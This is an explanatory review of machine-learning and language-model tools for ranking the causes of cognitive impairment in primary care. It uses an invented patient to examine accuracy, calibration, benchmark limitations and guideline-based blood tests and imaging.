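In these tests, an answer was correct if it matched the research centre's clinical diagnosis. Clinicians had based those diagnoses on much of the same evidence the model received, including the history, cognitive tests, ratings of everyday function and often the scans. A model can therefore score well by reproducing the clinicians' habits and mistakes.

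Some inputs nearly reveal the diagnosis. The researchers estimated how much each input contributed to the model's predictions, and one of the most important for normal cognition was a rating of cognitive status based on the neuropsychological examination. Medication lists can also reveal the diagnosis, because a patient who takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms, has usually been diagnosed already. Neither clue is likely to be available at a first appointment in general practice.

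The clinical diagnoses were often wrong as well. *Identifying dementia neuropathology using low‐burden clinical data* (Ren, Shahbaba and Stark, 2025) cites earlier work in which NACC's clinical diagnoses had positive predictive values of between 46% and 83% against autopsy findings.

Xue and colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing the model's probabilities with physical evidence of disease. Alzheimer's probabilities were higher in people with amyloid in the brain, among 440 NACC participants and among 1,108 from ADNI. Lewy body probabilities were higher in people whose scans showed a loss of dopamine signalling, although only 91 people had that scan. At autopsy, Alzheimer's probabilities rose with the severity of plaques and tangles, and vascular probabilities were higher in people with damaged small vessels or tiny old strokes.

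These results make it unlikely that the model only copies clinicians. But they compare groups, whose averages can differ clearly even when individuals overlap a great deal. The paper does not report how often autopsy confirmed Alzheimer's disease in patients for whom the model ranked it as the top cause. The check on frontotemporal dementia was less independent than the others because it relied partly on MRI, which the model receives as an input.

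### Models trained on autopsy findings and hospital scans

Later researchers have avoided the circularity by training on autopsy results from the start. Alz Forum's *Might AI Help Sharpen Dementia Diagnosis?* describes a model that Daisuke Ono of the Mayo Clinic in Florida presented in July 2026. The model uses routine medical records from 2,785 people who had cognitive symptoms and whose brains pathologists later examined. A language model searched the clinical notes for 197 neurological symptoms. Ono then trained six types of classifier on age at onset, the date each symptom first appeared, sex and family history, and CatBoost performed best.

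The overall AUROC was 0.77 with records up to one year after the first cognitive symptom and 0.82 with two more years of records. This gain may realistically reflect how much a clinician can learn by following a patient over time. The AUROC was 0.83 for Alzheimer's disease alone and 0.74 for Alzheimer's combined with Lewy body disease. It was highest, at about 0.95, for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and multiple system atrophy, two rare diseases that affect movement.

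Ono plans an app in which patients or carers enter symptoms and the primary care physician receives a list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities. The patients in the training data were very different from the people who would use the app. Nineteen per cent had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare movement and cognitive disorder, and the nine diagnostic groups did not include vascular dementia or any reversible cause. Ono tested the model on portions of the same Mayo data, so its performance elsewhere is unknown.

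Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied mixed disease in *Development and validation of interpretable multidomain models for multi‐pathology prediction*. They used records and autopsies from 1,463 people in two long-running US community studies to predict seven kinds of brain damage. Their model estimates the seven in a fixed order, starting with Alzheimer's changes, and each estimate feeds into the next so that the model can account for kinds of damage that tend to occur together. It outperformed a version that predicted each kind separately.

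The average AUROC was 0.80 in the original studies and 0.77 in 2,613 people from NACC. A shorter version with 15 inputs reached 0.75 in the original studies. Many of the inputs, such as blood pressure, MMSE score and walking ability, would be available in general practice, although the APOE gene test usually would not. Participants entered the dataset a median of 9.7 years before they died. The model therefore predicts what pathologists will eventually find in the brain, which may not be what is causing a patient's symptoms today. Chu and colleagues intend it for research, not diagnosis.

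Ren and colleagues tested how much a model could infer from information that a family doctor could reasonably collect: history, medication, physical examination, questionnaires about mood and function, and the MMSE. Using data from at least three visits about a year apart, the model predicted whether the amount of Alzheimer's-type damage at autopsy would be low, medium or high with an AUROC of 0.785. The AUROC was 0.769 with data from a single visit that added specialist cognitive tests. For damage to blood vessels, the corresponding figures were 0.762 and 0.753.

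Repeated simple assessments may therefore be about as informative as one visit with specialist testing. Primary care clinicians are well placed to make them because they often know patients for years, but the approach is slow for someone without earlier scores. The participants also came from NACC, where trained staff collect data on a standard form, and ordinary practice records would be less complete.

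*Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025) describes a model trained on 183,018 routine brain images from Massachusetts General Hospital and tested on images of 6,662 patients from another Boston hospital and outside sites. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, to 0.94 for MCI. The model performed considerably worse on images that differed markedly from the training set.

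The scans were more varied than those in a research cohort, but the diagnoses were less reliable because Leming and Im took them from codes in the hospital record, without specialist review. The test group included only 9 patients with Pick's disease and 26 with Lewy body dementia. Patients without dementia were 42 years old on average, compared with 60 for those with dementia, so a model could tell many of them apart by age alone.

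To measure how much the images contributed, the researchers trained a second model on only age, sex, ethnicity and technical details of the scan. Adding the image raised the AUROC by 0.275 for Lewy body dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease and 0.154 for vascular dementia. But the model did far worse with CT than with MRI, and a primary care patient may have had only a CT scan.

Other models depend on FDG-PET, a scan that shows how much sugar each part of the brain uses. Mayo Clinic reported in 2025 that its StateViewer software helped researchers identify the type of dementia in 88% of cases from a single scan. These models again do worse on mixed disease. *Deep learning for FDG-PET classification in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, a study of 277 people, reported an AUROC of 0.90 for Lewy body dementia but 0.71 for Lewy body and Alzheimer's disease together. Few patients have had a PET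 scan when they first see a primary care clinician, so these tools belong later in the work-up.

Choosing between two causes is easier than ranking ten, and accuracy can be misleading when one cause is much more common than the other. *Classification of AD and bvFTD using neuropsychological and neuropsychiatric variables* reports accuracies of 80% to 90% in separating Alzheimer's disease from the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia. Of the 1,616 people in that study, 1,498 had Alzheimer's disease, so diagnosing everyone with Alzheimer's would have been 93% accurate. The models did separate the two diseases better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Apathy and disinhibition were among the most informative features, and a clinician can ask an informant about both.

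### Calibration

A model can rank patients correctly even if its probabilities are wrong. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients have the disease. For example, about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of Alzheimer's disease should have it. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

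The performance measures that Xue and colleagues list do not include calibration, and their training method gives a reason to doubt it. For each cause, the model pays a penalty that depends on its output, *p*:

- if the cause is present: α × (1 − *p*)² × −ln(*p*)
- if the cause is absent: (1 − α) × *p*² × −ln(1 − *p*)

The squared terms reduce the penalty on cases that the model already gets right, so training focuses on difficult ones. The weight α, which makes rare causes count for more, is the square of the proportion of training patients without the cause. About 4% of patients in the whole dataset have Lewy body disease. At that proportion, α is 0.96², or 0.92, and a missed case is weighted about 12 times as heavily as a false alarm.

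If a model had no information about a patient, its calibrated estimates would match how common each cause is in the data, about 4% for Lewy body disease and 34% for Alzheimer's disease. But the estimates that give the lowest average penalty are about 43% for Lewy body disease and 41% for Alzheimer's. The model would therefore rank Lewy body disease slightly above Alzheimer's, which is more than eight times as common in the data.

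The distortion matters most when the patient's record is sparse, as it often is in general practice, and should be much smaller when the record is full. The model can still rank patients correctly for a single cause despite the weighting, so the AUROC can stay high. However, the weighting can change the order of causes listed for one patient, which is what the clinician sees. Developers would need to recalibrate the outputs on patients with known diagnoses before presenting them as probabilities.

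Chu and colleagues checked calibration and found generally good agreement between predicted and observed risks in their original data. They still list calibration among the things researchers must establish before anyone uses the model in a clinic.

### Correcting for a different mix of patients

Good calibration does not always survive a move to a new setting. Dang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders*, name poor performance across populations as a persistent problem for these models. One reason is that the mix of causes changes, and a simple correction can deal with that part of the problem:

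corrected score = model's probability × (cause's share in the clinic ÷ cause's share in training)

The software calculates this score for every cause, then divides each score by the total so that the results add up to one. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a cause depends on how well it fits the findings and how common it is. Dividing by the training share and multiplying by the clinic share replaces the estimate of how common the cause is in the training data with an estimate for the clinic.

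The table shows how this works for Mrs A, using **illustrative figures**. The training shares come from Xue and colleagues' counts, with each recorded diagnosis treated as a separate patient. The model outputs and clinic shares are invented.

| Main cause | Model's output | Share in training | Share in clinic | Score before rescaling | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 70% | 58% | 40% | 0.483 | 45% |
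| Psychiatric, including depression | 12% | 9% | 20% | 0.267 | 25% |
| Systemic, including drug effects | 4% | 3% | 15% | 0.200 | 19% |
| All other causes | 14% | 30% | 25% | 0.117 | 11% |

Alzheimer's disease still ranks first, but the two categories that contain Mrs A's treatable causes rise from a combined 16% to 44%. This strengthens the case for reviewing her oxybutynin and assessing her mood before anything else.

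The corrected probability depends on knowing what share of the clinic's cases each cause accounts for, and few practices know this. If systemic causes made up 5% of cases in the clinic and other causes 35%, the corrected probability for the systemic category would be 7% instead of 19%. A practice also cannot estimate these shares from its own records if its clinicians seldom look for drug effects.

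This version assumes that each patient has one main cause, but Mrs A could have several at once. If a model has a separate yes-or-no output for each cause, the software can apply the same correction to "present" and "absent" for each one. Suppose the model gives depression a 30% chance of contributing, and depression contributes in 12% of training patients and 25% of clinic patients. The score for "present" is 0.30 × 0.25 ÷ 0.12, or 0.625, and the score for "absent" is 0.70 × 0.75 ÷ 0.88, or 0.597. Rescaling the two scores to add up to 100% gives a 51% probability that depression is contributing, without requiring a lower probability of Alzheimer's disease.

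Both versions assume that patients with a given cause have the same pattern of findings in the clinic as in the training data, and that only the proportions of causes differ. This is doubtful in primary care, where patients often come in earlier and with milder symptoms. The stage of disease matters, since Xue and colleagues' model separated Alzheimer's disease from other causes far better in people with dementia than in people with MCI. Nobody has established whether Mrs A has dementia or MCI, and the training shares in her example come only from people with dementia. If she has MCI, changing the shares will not make up for findings that do little to distinguish one cause from another.

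The correction also cannot add a cause that the training data left out. Ono's model has no category for depression or drug effects, so oxybutynin would not appear on Mrs A's list whatever clinic shares were used.

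## Ranking causes with language models

Unlike a trained classifier, a language model has no fixed list of causes. It can name oxybutynin as a possible cause of Mrs A's forgetfulness, and it can work from a clinic letter as written. But its ranking does not come from counting patients with known diagnoses, so nobody can assume its probabilities are accurate or adjust them for the mix of patients in a particular practice.

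### From free text to a ranked list

The software splits the patient's notes and the clinician's question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model responds to a request for a differential diagnosis with a list of possible causes because its training text contained many descriptions of patients followed by such lists.

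The causes are listed in the order the model wrote them. A figure such as "70%" beside Alzheimer's disease is also generated text. Each word depends on the words before it, so a cause named early affects the reasons that follow. Many recent models write out intermediate working before they answer, so other causes can enter the text before the model chooses one.

Developers can give a language model guidelines, tools and a fixed sequence of steps. With guidelines in the prompt, the model can compare the patient's findings with the actual diagnostic criteria. Tools can do tasks that language models do badly, such as measuring the volume of a brain region. A fixed sequence can require the model to summarise the findings, list several causes and look for evidence against each one before it chooses one. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* reports that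 a prompt of this kind improved diagnoses on radiology quiz cases. Alshamlan's chatbot is stricter because it uses a decision tree, which always gives the same stage of dementia for the same ratings.

Some evidence supports leaving the calculations to other software. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebra*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a medical model written versions of hospital records and asked which patients would be diagnosed with dementia within one to three years. None had an AUROC above 0.68. Cerebra, in which trained models make the estimates and software agents combine and explain them, reached 0.80. But it had the advantage of training on patients from the same hospital, and the task was to predict a coded diagnosis rather than find its cause.

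### How AD-CARE works

*AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines guidelines, tools and a fixed sequence of steps. The user enters the patient's details, cognitive test scores, functional assessments and laboratory results, and can also upload an MRI scan and genetic data.

1. **Planner.** A language model works out what the user is asking and which data are available. It breaks the question into tasks and chooses a tool for each.
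2. **Tools.** Four programs measure the volume of the whole brain, the hippocampus (a region important for memory), the grey matter and the white matter. A fifth calculates genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a sixth predicts what the patient's MRI will look like 6 to 18 months later.
3. **Coordinator.** A second language model checks that each tool ran and that its output is plausible. If a check fails, the planner runs the tool again, up to a set limit. The coordinator then compares all the findings with diagnostic guidelines and example cases.
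4. **Report.** The coordinator writes a diagnosis with a confidence level, the evidence for and against it, an explanation of how it resolved any conflicts, and recommendations.

When a type of data is missing, AD-CARE's planner leaves out the tools that need it and does not estimate the missing data. All six tools need an MRI scan or genetic data, and Mrs A has neither, so for her AD-CARE would use only a language model with guidelines and examples.

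AD-CARE's diagnosis is always normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's disease, a much narrower range than a differential. The researchers did not divide MCI by cause, and they counted dementia as Alzheimer's disease if Alzheimer's was the main cause, even when the patient had other diseases. The report on Mrs A could mention depression or oxybutynin, but neither could be her diagnosis, and nobody has tested how well AD-CARE recognises either.

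### What the 84.9% accuracy means

Hou and colleagues tested AD-CARE on 10,303 cases from four research cohorts and two Chinese hospitals, counting repeat visits by the same person as separate cases. AD-CARE's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 84.9% of cases. The table compares its accuracy with the result of giving everyone in a cohort that cohort's most common diagnosis.

| Cohort | Cases | Most common diagnosis | Accuracy if everyone got that diagnosis | AD-CARE's accuracy |
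|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, North America | 5,195 | MCI | 45% | 80.4% |
| NACC, United States | 1,972 | Normal | 63% | About 85%, calculated from the overall result |
| AIBL, Australia | 1,635 | Normal | 73% | 90.9% |
| OASIS, United States | 822 | Normal | 86% | 98.8% |
| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | 469 | Alzheimer's disease | 58% | 87.4% |
| Sun Yat-sen University hospital, Guangzhou | 210 | Alzheimer's disease | 75% | 85.7% |

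AD-CARE does much better than the simple method, which would be right in 57% of all cases. Its 98.8% in OASIS is the least informative result, because that cohort had no MCI cases and the system only had to separate healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease.

Most of the accuracy comes from the language model. The researchers ran eight models on the ADNI cases, both alone and inside AD-CARE. The models were right in 69% to 77% of cases alone and in 79% to 80% inside AD-CARE. GPT-4o gained almost 11 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini, the best of the eight on its own, gained about two. A practice using AD-CARE could therefore choose a cheap model with little loss of accuracy. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results do not show whether the tools and guidelines would still help a stronger model.

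A more serious doubt is that the inputs may have included the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), which research cohorts commonly use to decide who is normal, who has MCI and who has dementia. Hou and colleagues list "functional assessments" among the inputs, but the main text does not name the instruments. If the CDR was among them, the model received much of the answer. In the cohorts that supplied CDR scores, the reported average was close to 0 for normal cases and about 0.45 for MCI. Everyone in the OASIS normal group scored 0, so a program that only checked whether the score was above 0 might do about as well as AD-CARE.

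Even without the CDR, AD-CARE, like Xue and colleagues' model, would use much of the same evidence that clinicians used to make the original diagnoses. Mrs A's record contains much less of that evidence. The AD-CARE researchers say that accuracy stayed stable when some types of data were missing, but they included only cases with an MRI scan taken within three months of the diagnosis.

AD-CARE's performance varied less between patient groups than the performance of language models used alone. On average, differences in accuracy, sensitivity and related measures were 21% to 68% smaller between Asian, Black and White patients, and 28% to 51% smaller between four age groups. The researchers did not compare performance by patients' education or language.

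### The reader study

Two neurologists and three radiologists diagnosed 100 ADNI cases, first on their own and then with AD-CARE's report. Their accuracy rose from 69–77% to 79–85%, with each reader improving by 6 to 11 percentage points. The median time per case fell from 59 to 23 seconds.

All the readers read the cases unaided first, then read them again with the report on the same day. People read a familiar case faster, and may read it more accurately, even without help. If half the readers had started with the report, the researchers could have separated the effect of AD-CARE from the effect of rereading the cases.

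The readers may also have copied the software's answers. AD-CARE was about 80% accurate on ADNI cases, so a reader who always accepted its answer would have scored about as well as the junior neurologist (79%) and the junior radiologist (80%) did with its help. The senior radiologist's score of 85% is better evidence that a reader can combine the report with independent judgement. No primary care clinicians took part.

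### Why models score worse on differentials

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models produce a differential diagnosis, though in general medicine. The researchers gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case proceeds from the differential to tests, final diagnosis and management, and the models had to give every answer that applied to each question. The researchers ran each case three times, and medical students marked the responses against the manual's answers.

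Mass General Brigham, which led the study, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. But the models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis.

The scoring explains a good part of that gap. A response counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question offers ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. A final diagnosis usually requires naming only one condition, so there are fewer ways to fail.

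The paper's statistical analysis supports this explanation. In a regression on accuracy per question, differentials scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses. The failure rates suggest a gap of 70 points or more, so the accuracy scores in the regression apparently included credit for partly correct answers. Differentials are still a real weakness, since they scored lowest on both measures. Some of this weakness may reflect the order of the questions, because the models had to list possible causes before they saw the test results.

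Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their study cannot establish this, because they scored a list with one cause too many as a failure, the same as a list with one too few, and they did not give the questions to clinicians. They also switched off optional reasoning settings and web search, so the results probably understate what the same models could do in normal use.

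A rubric in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) is better suited to the question. It gives separate marks for the breadth and order of the differential and for considering competing causes and contrary evidence. Another language model did the marking, and a researcher checked 50 of the 1,008 results.

### What dementia tests have measured

*ADRD-Bench* (Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on dementia knowledge. It used 1,352 questions from seven existing medical tests and 149 new ones about caring for someone with dementia. GPT-5.2 scored 90% on the existing questions and 97% on the new ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91% and 93%.

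The first set of questions was already public, so some models may have seen the answers in training. This seems more likely because a small open model with eight billion parameters scored 88%, close to the scores of the best commercial models. High scores on exam questions are also common now. In *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, ChatGPT and Gemini each answered 78 of 83 sample questions for the UK specialist neurology exam correctly, and Claude answered 66 correctly.

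A small part of ADRD-Bench is closer to decision support. In 29 of its questions, the model has to find an error in a clinical text. GPT-5.2 found 93% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.5 found 62%, but nearly all the other models found half or fewer.

The models tended to overgeneralise on the caregiving questions. When asked whether "the Alzheimer's patient" is unable to perform basic daily activities, 85% of them answered true. The expected answer was false, because people in the early stages can usually perform them. The wording is ambiguous, but the mistake is relevant to Mrs A. A model that associates Alzheimer's disease with dependence could conclude that she has dementia even though nobody has asked about her daily life.

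None of these tests required a ranked list of causes. For *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) searched for peer-reviewed studies of generative language models in Alzheimer's disease and MCI up to April 2026 and found 11. Only three concerned diagnosis. Two used language models to classify brain scans, and the third extracted test scores from notes. In one of the scan studies, accuracy at separating normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's disease fell from 94% in ADNI to 86% in NACC. Only two of the 11 studies counted invented or incorrect statements, and none tested a model during patient care.

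### From GPT-4 to newer models

Two small studies from 2023 did test GPT-4 on differential diagnosis. That model is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the cases still show what can go wrong.

In *Limitations of GPT‐4 in analyzing real‐life medical notes related to cognitive impairment*, Shea and Ma (2023) gave GPT-4 the histories of ten patients, nearly all from a Hong Kong memory clinic. The notes stopped just before the clinician ordered further tests. GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct in three cases, and in four more, its other suggestions or recommended tests could have led to the right answer. The clinician's first diagnosis was correct in nine cases, but the clinician had the advantage of having met the patients.

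In *Evaluating the performance of large language models*, Koga, Martin and Dickson (2023) tested GPT-4 on summaries of 25 patients whose diagnoses they knew from autopsy. GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 52% of cases and included it in its list in 84%. The neuropathologist who made the autopsy diagnoses also wrote the summaries, and may have selected the most telling details. That could help explain why GPT-4 did better here than on the Hong Kong notes.

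The results of later comparisons also depend heavily on which cases were used. *Large language models for neurology* (Wunsch and Hier, 2026) cites a study of 28 real patients in which neurologists were right 75% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and Gemini 46%. It also cites a test on only five published cases, chosen for their difficulty, in which a specialised system called Neura scored 86% and neurologists 55%.

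Published tests of the newest models come mostly from other fields. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified which of four blistering mouth diseases the patient had in 92% of 200 cases. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, specialists rated the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to ten invented cases, with median scores from 5.2 to 6.8 out of 7. Current models would therefore probably do much better than GPT-4 on dementia cases, but these tests do not measure how often they would rank the causes correctly from an ordinary general practice record.

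*Reading between the Lines* (2026) is closer to Mrs A's problem. The researchers gave open-weight models transcripts of recorded clinical interviews and asked them to rate dementia and depression on two separate scales, so a model can rate a patient highly on both.

### Characteristic errors

**Invented findings.** A model may state something that is not in the record, or rely on a false statement that is in it. Adiniaev and colleagues cite a study in which models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases. A model may also fill a gap in the record, for example by writing that Mrs A "remains independent". AD-CARE's coordinator checks its tools' output, but this does not protect against a false statement in the history. Software can reduce the risk by quoting the record for each finding and marking any finding without a source. This would confirm that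 the facts are in the record, but not that the model's written reasons explain its ranking.

GPT-4 favoured common causes over rare ones. One of the Hong Kong patients had Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rapidly fatal prion disease. GPT-4 answered "dementia" without naming a cause, and its alternatives included depression and delirium but no prion disease. Another patient had an inherited disease of the small blood vessels. GPT-4 diagnosed vascular dementia, which was correct but incomplete, and missed the significance of a strong family history of stroke at a young age.

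In general practice, common causes should usually come first, but it is a mistake to ignore a clue that points elsewhere or to leave out a rare cause that needs urgent action. GPT-4 ranked Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease first in the only such case among the autopsy summaries, so it could recognise the disease from some descriptions. Newer models seem better at recognising rare diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, three of the four models named the right disease in 36 of 40 cases. Every disease in that test was rare, so the test could not measure how often the models would suggest a rare disease for a patient with a common one.

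A language model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compared answers to 180 cases in two languages, with two physicians independently marking each answer. The language of the prompt affected both the reasoning and the accuracy of the diagnosis. Adiniaev and colleagues cite research in which a patient's style of communication changed a model's advice on how urgently to seek care. Two patients with the same disease could get different rankings because one patient's daughter writes "a bit forgetful" and the other's writes "losing her memory".

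Answers can also change when the wording of a case stays the same, because the model may pick different tokens each time. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* tested for this by giving each dental case to each model in three separate conversations at least 48 hours apart. A dementia tool needs the same test, and it also needs to be tested on versions of each case that state the same facts in different words.

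A model may choose a cause early and interpret the remaining evidence to fit it. For one of the Hong Kong patients, who had sleep apnoea, GPT-4's first diagnosis was MCI with memory loss, which describes the patient's state but doesn't explain it. Sleep apnoea came third among the alternatives, so a clinician who stopped at the first diagnosis would have missed a treatable cause. Making the model follow a fixed sequence of steps that includes giving evidence against its leading cause should help, provided the software also checks that the evidence is real.

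### A useful list for Mrs A

A language model given Mrs A's record could output "probable early Alzheimer's disease" with several good reasons. The output might be correct, but it would not help her clinician decide what to do about the oxybutynin, and it would not show that nobody has asked how she manages at home.

A more useful answer would first state that she is probably impaired and that the record does not show whether she has MCI or dementia. It would then list causes that may be acting together, as in this invented example.

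| Possible cause | Evidence in the record | Information still needed | What would change its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Age 74; 14 months of forgetfulness | Whether the decline was gradual; where she lost points on the MoCA | Higher if she lost most of her points on word recall; lower if her score recovers after treatment for other causes |
| Depression | Low mood | How severe it is; whether it began before the forgetfulness | Higher if low mood came first; lower if her memory keeps getting worse as her mood improves |
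| Oxybutynin | On her medicine list | Whether she takes it, and when she started | Higher if the forgetfulness began soon after she started it; removed if she stopped taking it long ago |
| Vascular disease | Apixaban, which doctors often prescribe for a heart rhythm disorder that can cause strokes | Why she takes it; any history of stroke or sudden decline | Higher if she has had a stroke or got worse in sudden steps |
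| Thyroid disease, vitamin B12 deficiency or sleep apnoea | None | Blood results; whether she snores or stops breathing at night | Higher if a test is abnormal or someone has seen her stop breathing |
| Lewy body disease | None | Hallucinations, acting out dreams, marked changes from day to day | Higher if she has any of these |

This list ranks causes by likelihood, but the clinician may investigate them in a different order. Oxybutynin is third but is worth checking first, because discussing her medicines takes a few minutes and the drug's effects may be reversible. The software should show the two orders separately, so that a cause does not look more likely just because it is easy to check.

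Finding a treatable cause should not remove Alzheimer's disease from the list. In one case Koga and colleagues studied, clinicians had diagnosed pseudodementia, meaning cognitive symptoms caused by a psychiatric illness such as depression. The autopsy showed Alzheimer's disease, which GPT-4 had ranked first. Even if Mrs A's mood improves with treatment, she needs another cognitive test.

The software should also run Mrs A's case several times with the facts reordered and reworded. If depression and Alzheimer's disease keep changing places, it should present them as too close to rank. But important new information should change the list. For example, if her daughter remembers that Mrs A started oxybutynin a month before the forgetfulness began, oxybutynin should move up from third place. If it doesn't, the clinician has good reason to distrust the ranking.

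## Recommending blood tests and brain imaging

Software cannot choose tests simply by working down a ranked list of possible causes. In the invented list for Mrs A, thyroid disease is near the bottom because nothing in her record suggests it. Her clinician should still order a thyroid test among the first, because it is cheap and an underactive thyroid needs treatment whether or not it explains her memory problems. Alzheimer's disease is at the top of the list, but no test in the standard blood panel can confirm it.

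### From a list of causes to an order

A system can build the order in stages:

1. It starts with the tests that guidelines recommend for nearly everyone with cognitive impairment, whatever the ranking.
2. For each cause on the list, it looks up what information would move that cause up or down. Often this is a question or a physical examination, and no laboratory is involved.
3. It adds a further test only if something about the patient calls for it and the result could change what the clinician does next.
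4. It removes tests that already have a recent result, and checks for obstacles such as a pacemaker that is unsafe in an MRI scanner.
5. It shows the clinician a draft order with a reason beside each test. The clinician edits the draft and signs it.

Errors in the ranking affect the third stage, because a cause missing from the list prompts no extra test. The first stage limits the damage, since Mrs A would get the thyroid test even if the software left thyroid disease off the list.

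### What guidelines recommend

*Alzheimer's Association clinical practice guideline for the Diagnostic Evaluation, Testing, Counseling* (DETeCD-ADRD), by Atri, Dickerson and colleagues, gives the most detailed US advice for primary care. It covers people with symptoms and does not address screening people without them. It sorts tests into four tiers, from those that almost every impaired patient should have to those for rare cases.

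The table compares its first tier with two other lists. One is from *Evaluation of Suspected Dementia*, the December 2025 review in *American Family Physician*. The other is the Brazilian Academy of Neurology's list, now more than ten years old, as reported in *Diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease in Brazil*. "No" means a test is not on the first-line list.

| Blood test | What it can reveal | DETeCD-ADRD | US family medicine review | Brazilian list |
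|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full blood count | Anaemia, signs of infection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metabolic panel | Dehydration; kidney or liver failure; abnormal sodium, calcium or glucose | Yes, plus magnesium and phosphate | Yes | Kidney, liver, albumin and calcium |
| Thyroid-stimulating hormone | An underactive or overactive thyroid | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus thyroxine |
| Vitamin B12 | B12 deficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
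| Homocysteine | B12 deficiency that the B12 level can miss; vascular risk | Yes | No | No |
| ESR and C-reactive protein | Inflammation, infection or cancer, without showing which | Yes | No | No |
| Folate | Folate deficiency | Selected patients | Yes | No |
| Syphilis | Syphilis, which can damage the brain | Selected patients | No | Yes |
| HIV | HIV infection | Selected patients | No | Under 60 only |

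All three lists include the blood count, the thyroid test and B12. They differ on tests whose value depends on local disease or on how much a health system will pay for a small chance of a useful result. The Brazilian paper cites the characteristics of the country's population as the reason its list is longer than that of the American Academy of Neurology, which at the time recommended only thyroid and B12 tests. A product sold in several countries needs a separate list for each and should show the clinician which one it is using.

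Guidelines also differ on who needs the panel. UCSF advises blood tests for every patient with a cognitive concern. Atri and colleagues expect a history, an examination and a cognitive test to show no impairment in many people who raise a concern, and they see no need to test that group further.

Atri and colleagues give the first-tier panel and brain imaging an A, their highest strength of recommendation, while *American Family Physician* gives similar advice a C, its lowest rating. The A means that the expert group thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and burdens for most patients. The group reworded its first eleven recommendations over several rounds so that each could earn that grade. The C describes the evidence, which is expert opinion and consensus because there are no clinical trials. If software displayed "Grade A" beside a blood test, many clinicians would think that trials support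 it.

Some patients may need tests from the higher tiers. Tier 2 includes HIV and syphilis tests, methylmalonic acid (a more specific check for B12 deficiency) and a sleep study for suspected apnoea. The clinician picks one or a few of these to answer a specific question. Tiers 3 and 4 include spinal fluid analysis, specialised scans and antibody tests. Clinicians use these mostly for unusual or rapidly worsening illness, usually in consultation with a specialist. When the group wrote its guideline, blood tests for Alzheimer's proteins were not yet in any of the four tiers.

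The guidance is less clear about who should order Tier 2 tests. The full guideline lets any clinician order them when the diagnosis remains uncertain, but the Alzheimer's Association's two-page decision guide for primary care lists Tiers 2 to 4 among the steps a specialist may take after referral. A rule engine based on the short guide could refer a patient who snores to a memory specialist when the family doctor could have arranged the sleep study.

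For imaging, both US sources recommend an MRI scan without contrast dye, or CT if MRI is unavailable or unsafe. A scan can show a tumour, a stroke, excess fluid or small bleeds, as well as where the brain has shrunk. Shrinkage in the inner temporal lobes and the parietal lobes fits Alzheimer's disease, and shrinkage in the frontal lobes fits frontotemporal dementia. A scan without these changes does not rule out either disease. Atri and colleagues would avoid scanning a bed-bound patient with long-standing, very severe dementia without a compelling reason, so a rule to order an MRI for everyone needs an exception.

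*Effects of general practitioner training and family support services* summarises an earlier German guideline for general practitioners, which recommended imaging only for patients whose findings were unclear. Other guidelines have recommended a scan for nearly all patients. The German policy is reasonable if the only purpose of a scan is to find a treatable cause. But doctors now also use scans to support a specific diagnosis, and they need an MRI to look for small bleeds before giving an anti-amyloid antibody. A patient who would not want or qualify for the antibody has less to gain from the scan.

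### How often treatment restores cognition

Doctors often find a treatable condition in people with dementia, but treating it seldom reverses the dementia. The largest review is Clarfield's *The decreasing prevalence of reversible dementias*. *Reversible dementias* (Tripathi and Vibha, 2009) compares Clarfield's results with those of an earlier review, *Reversible dementia* (Weytingh, Bossuyt and van Crevel, 1995).

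| Review | Patients | Potentially reversible condition | Partly recovered | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weytingh and colleagues, 1995 | 1,551 | 13.2% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Clarfield, 2003 | 5,620 | 9% | 0.29% | 0.31% |

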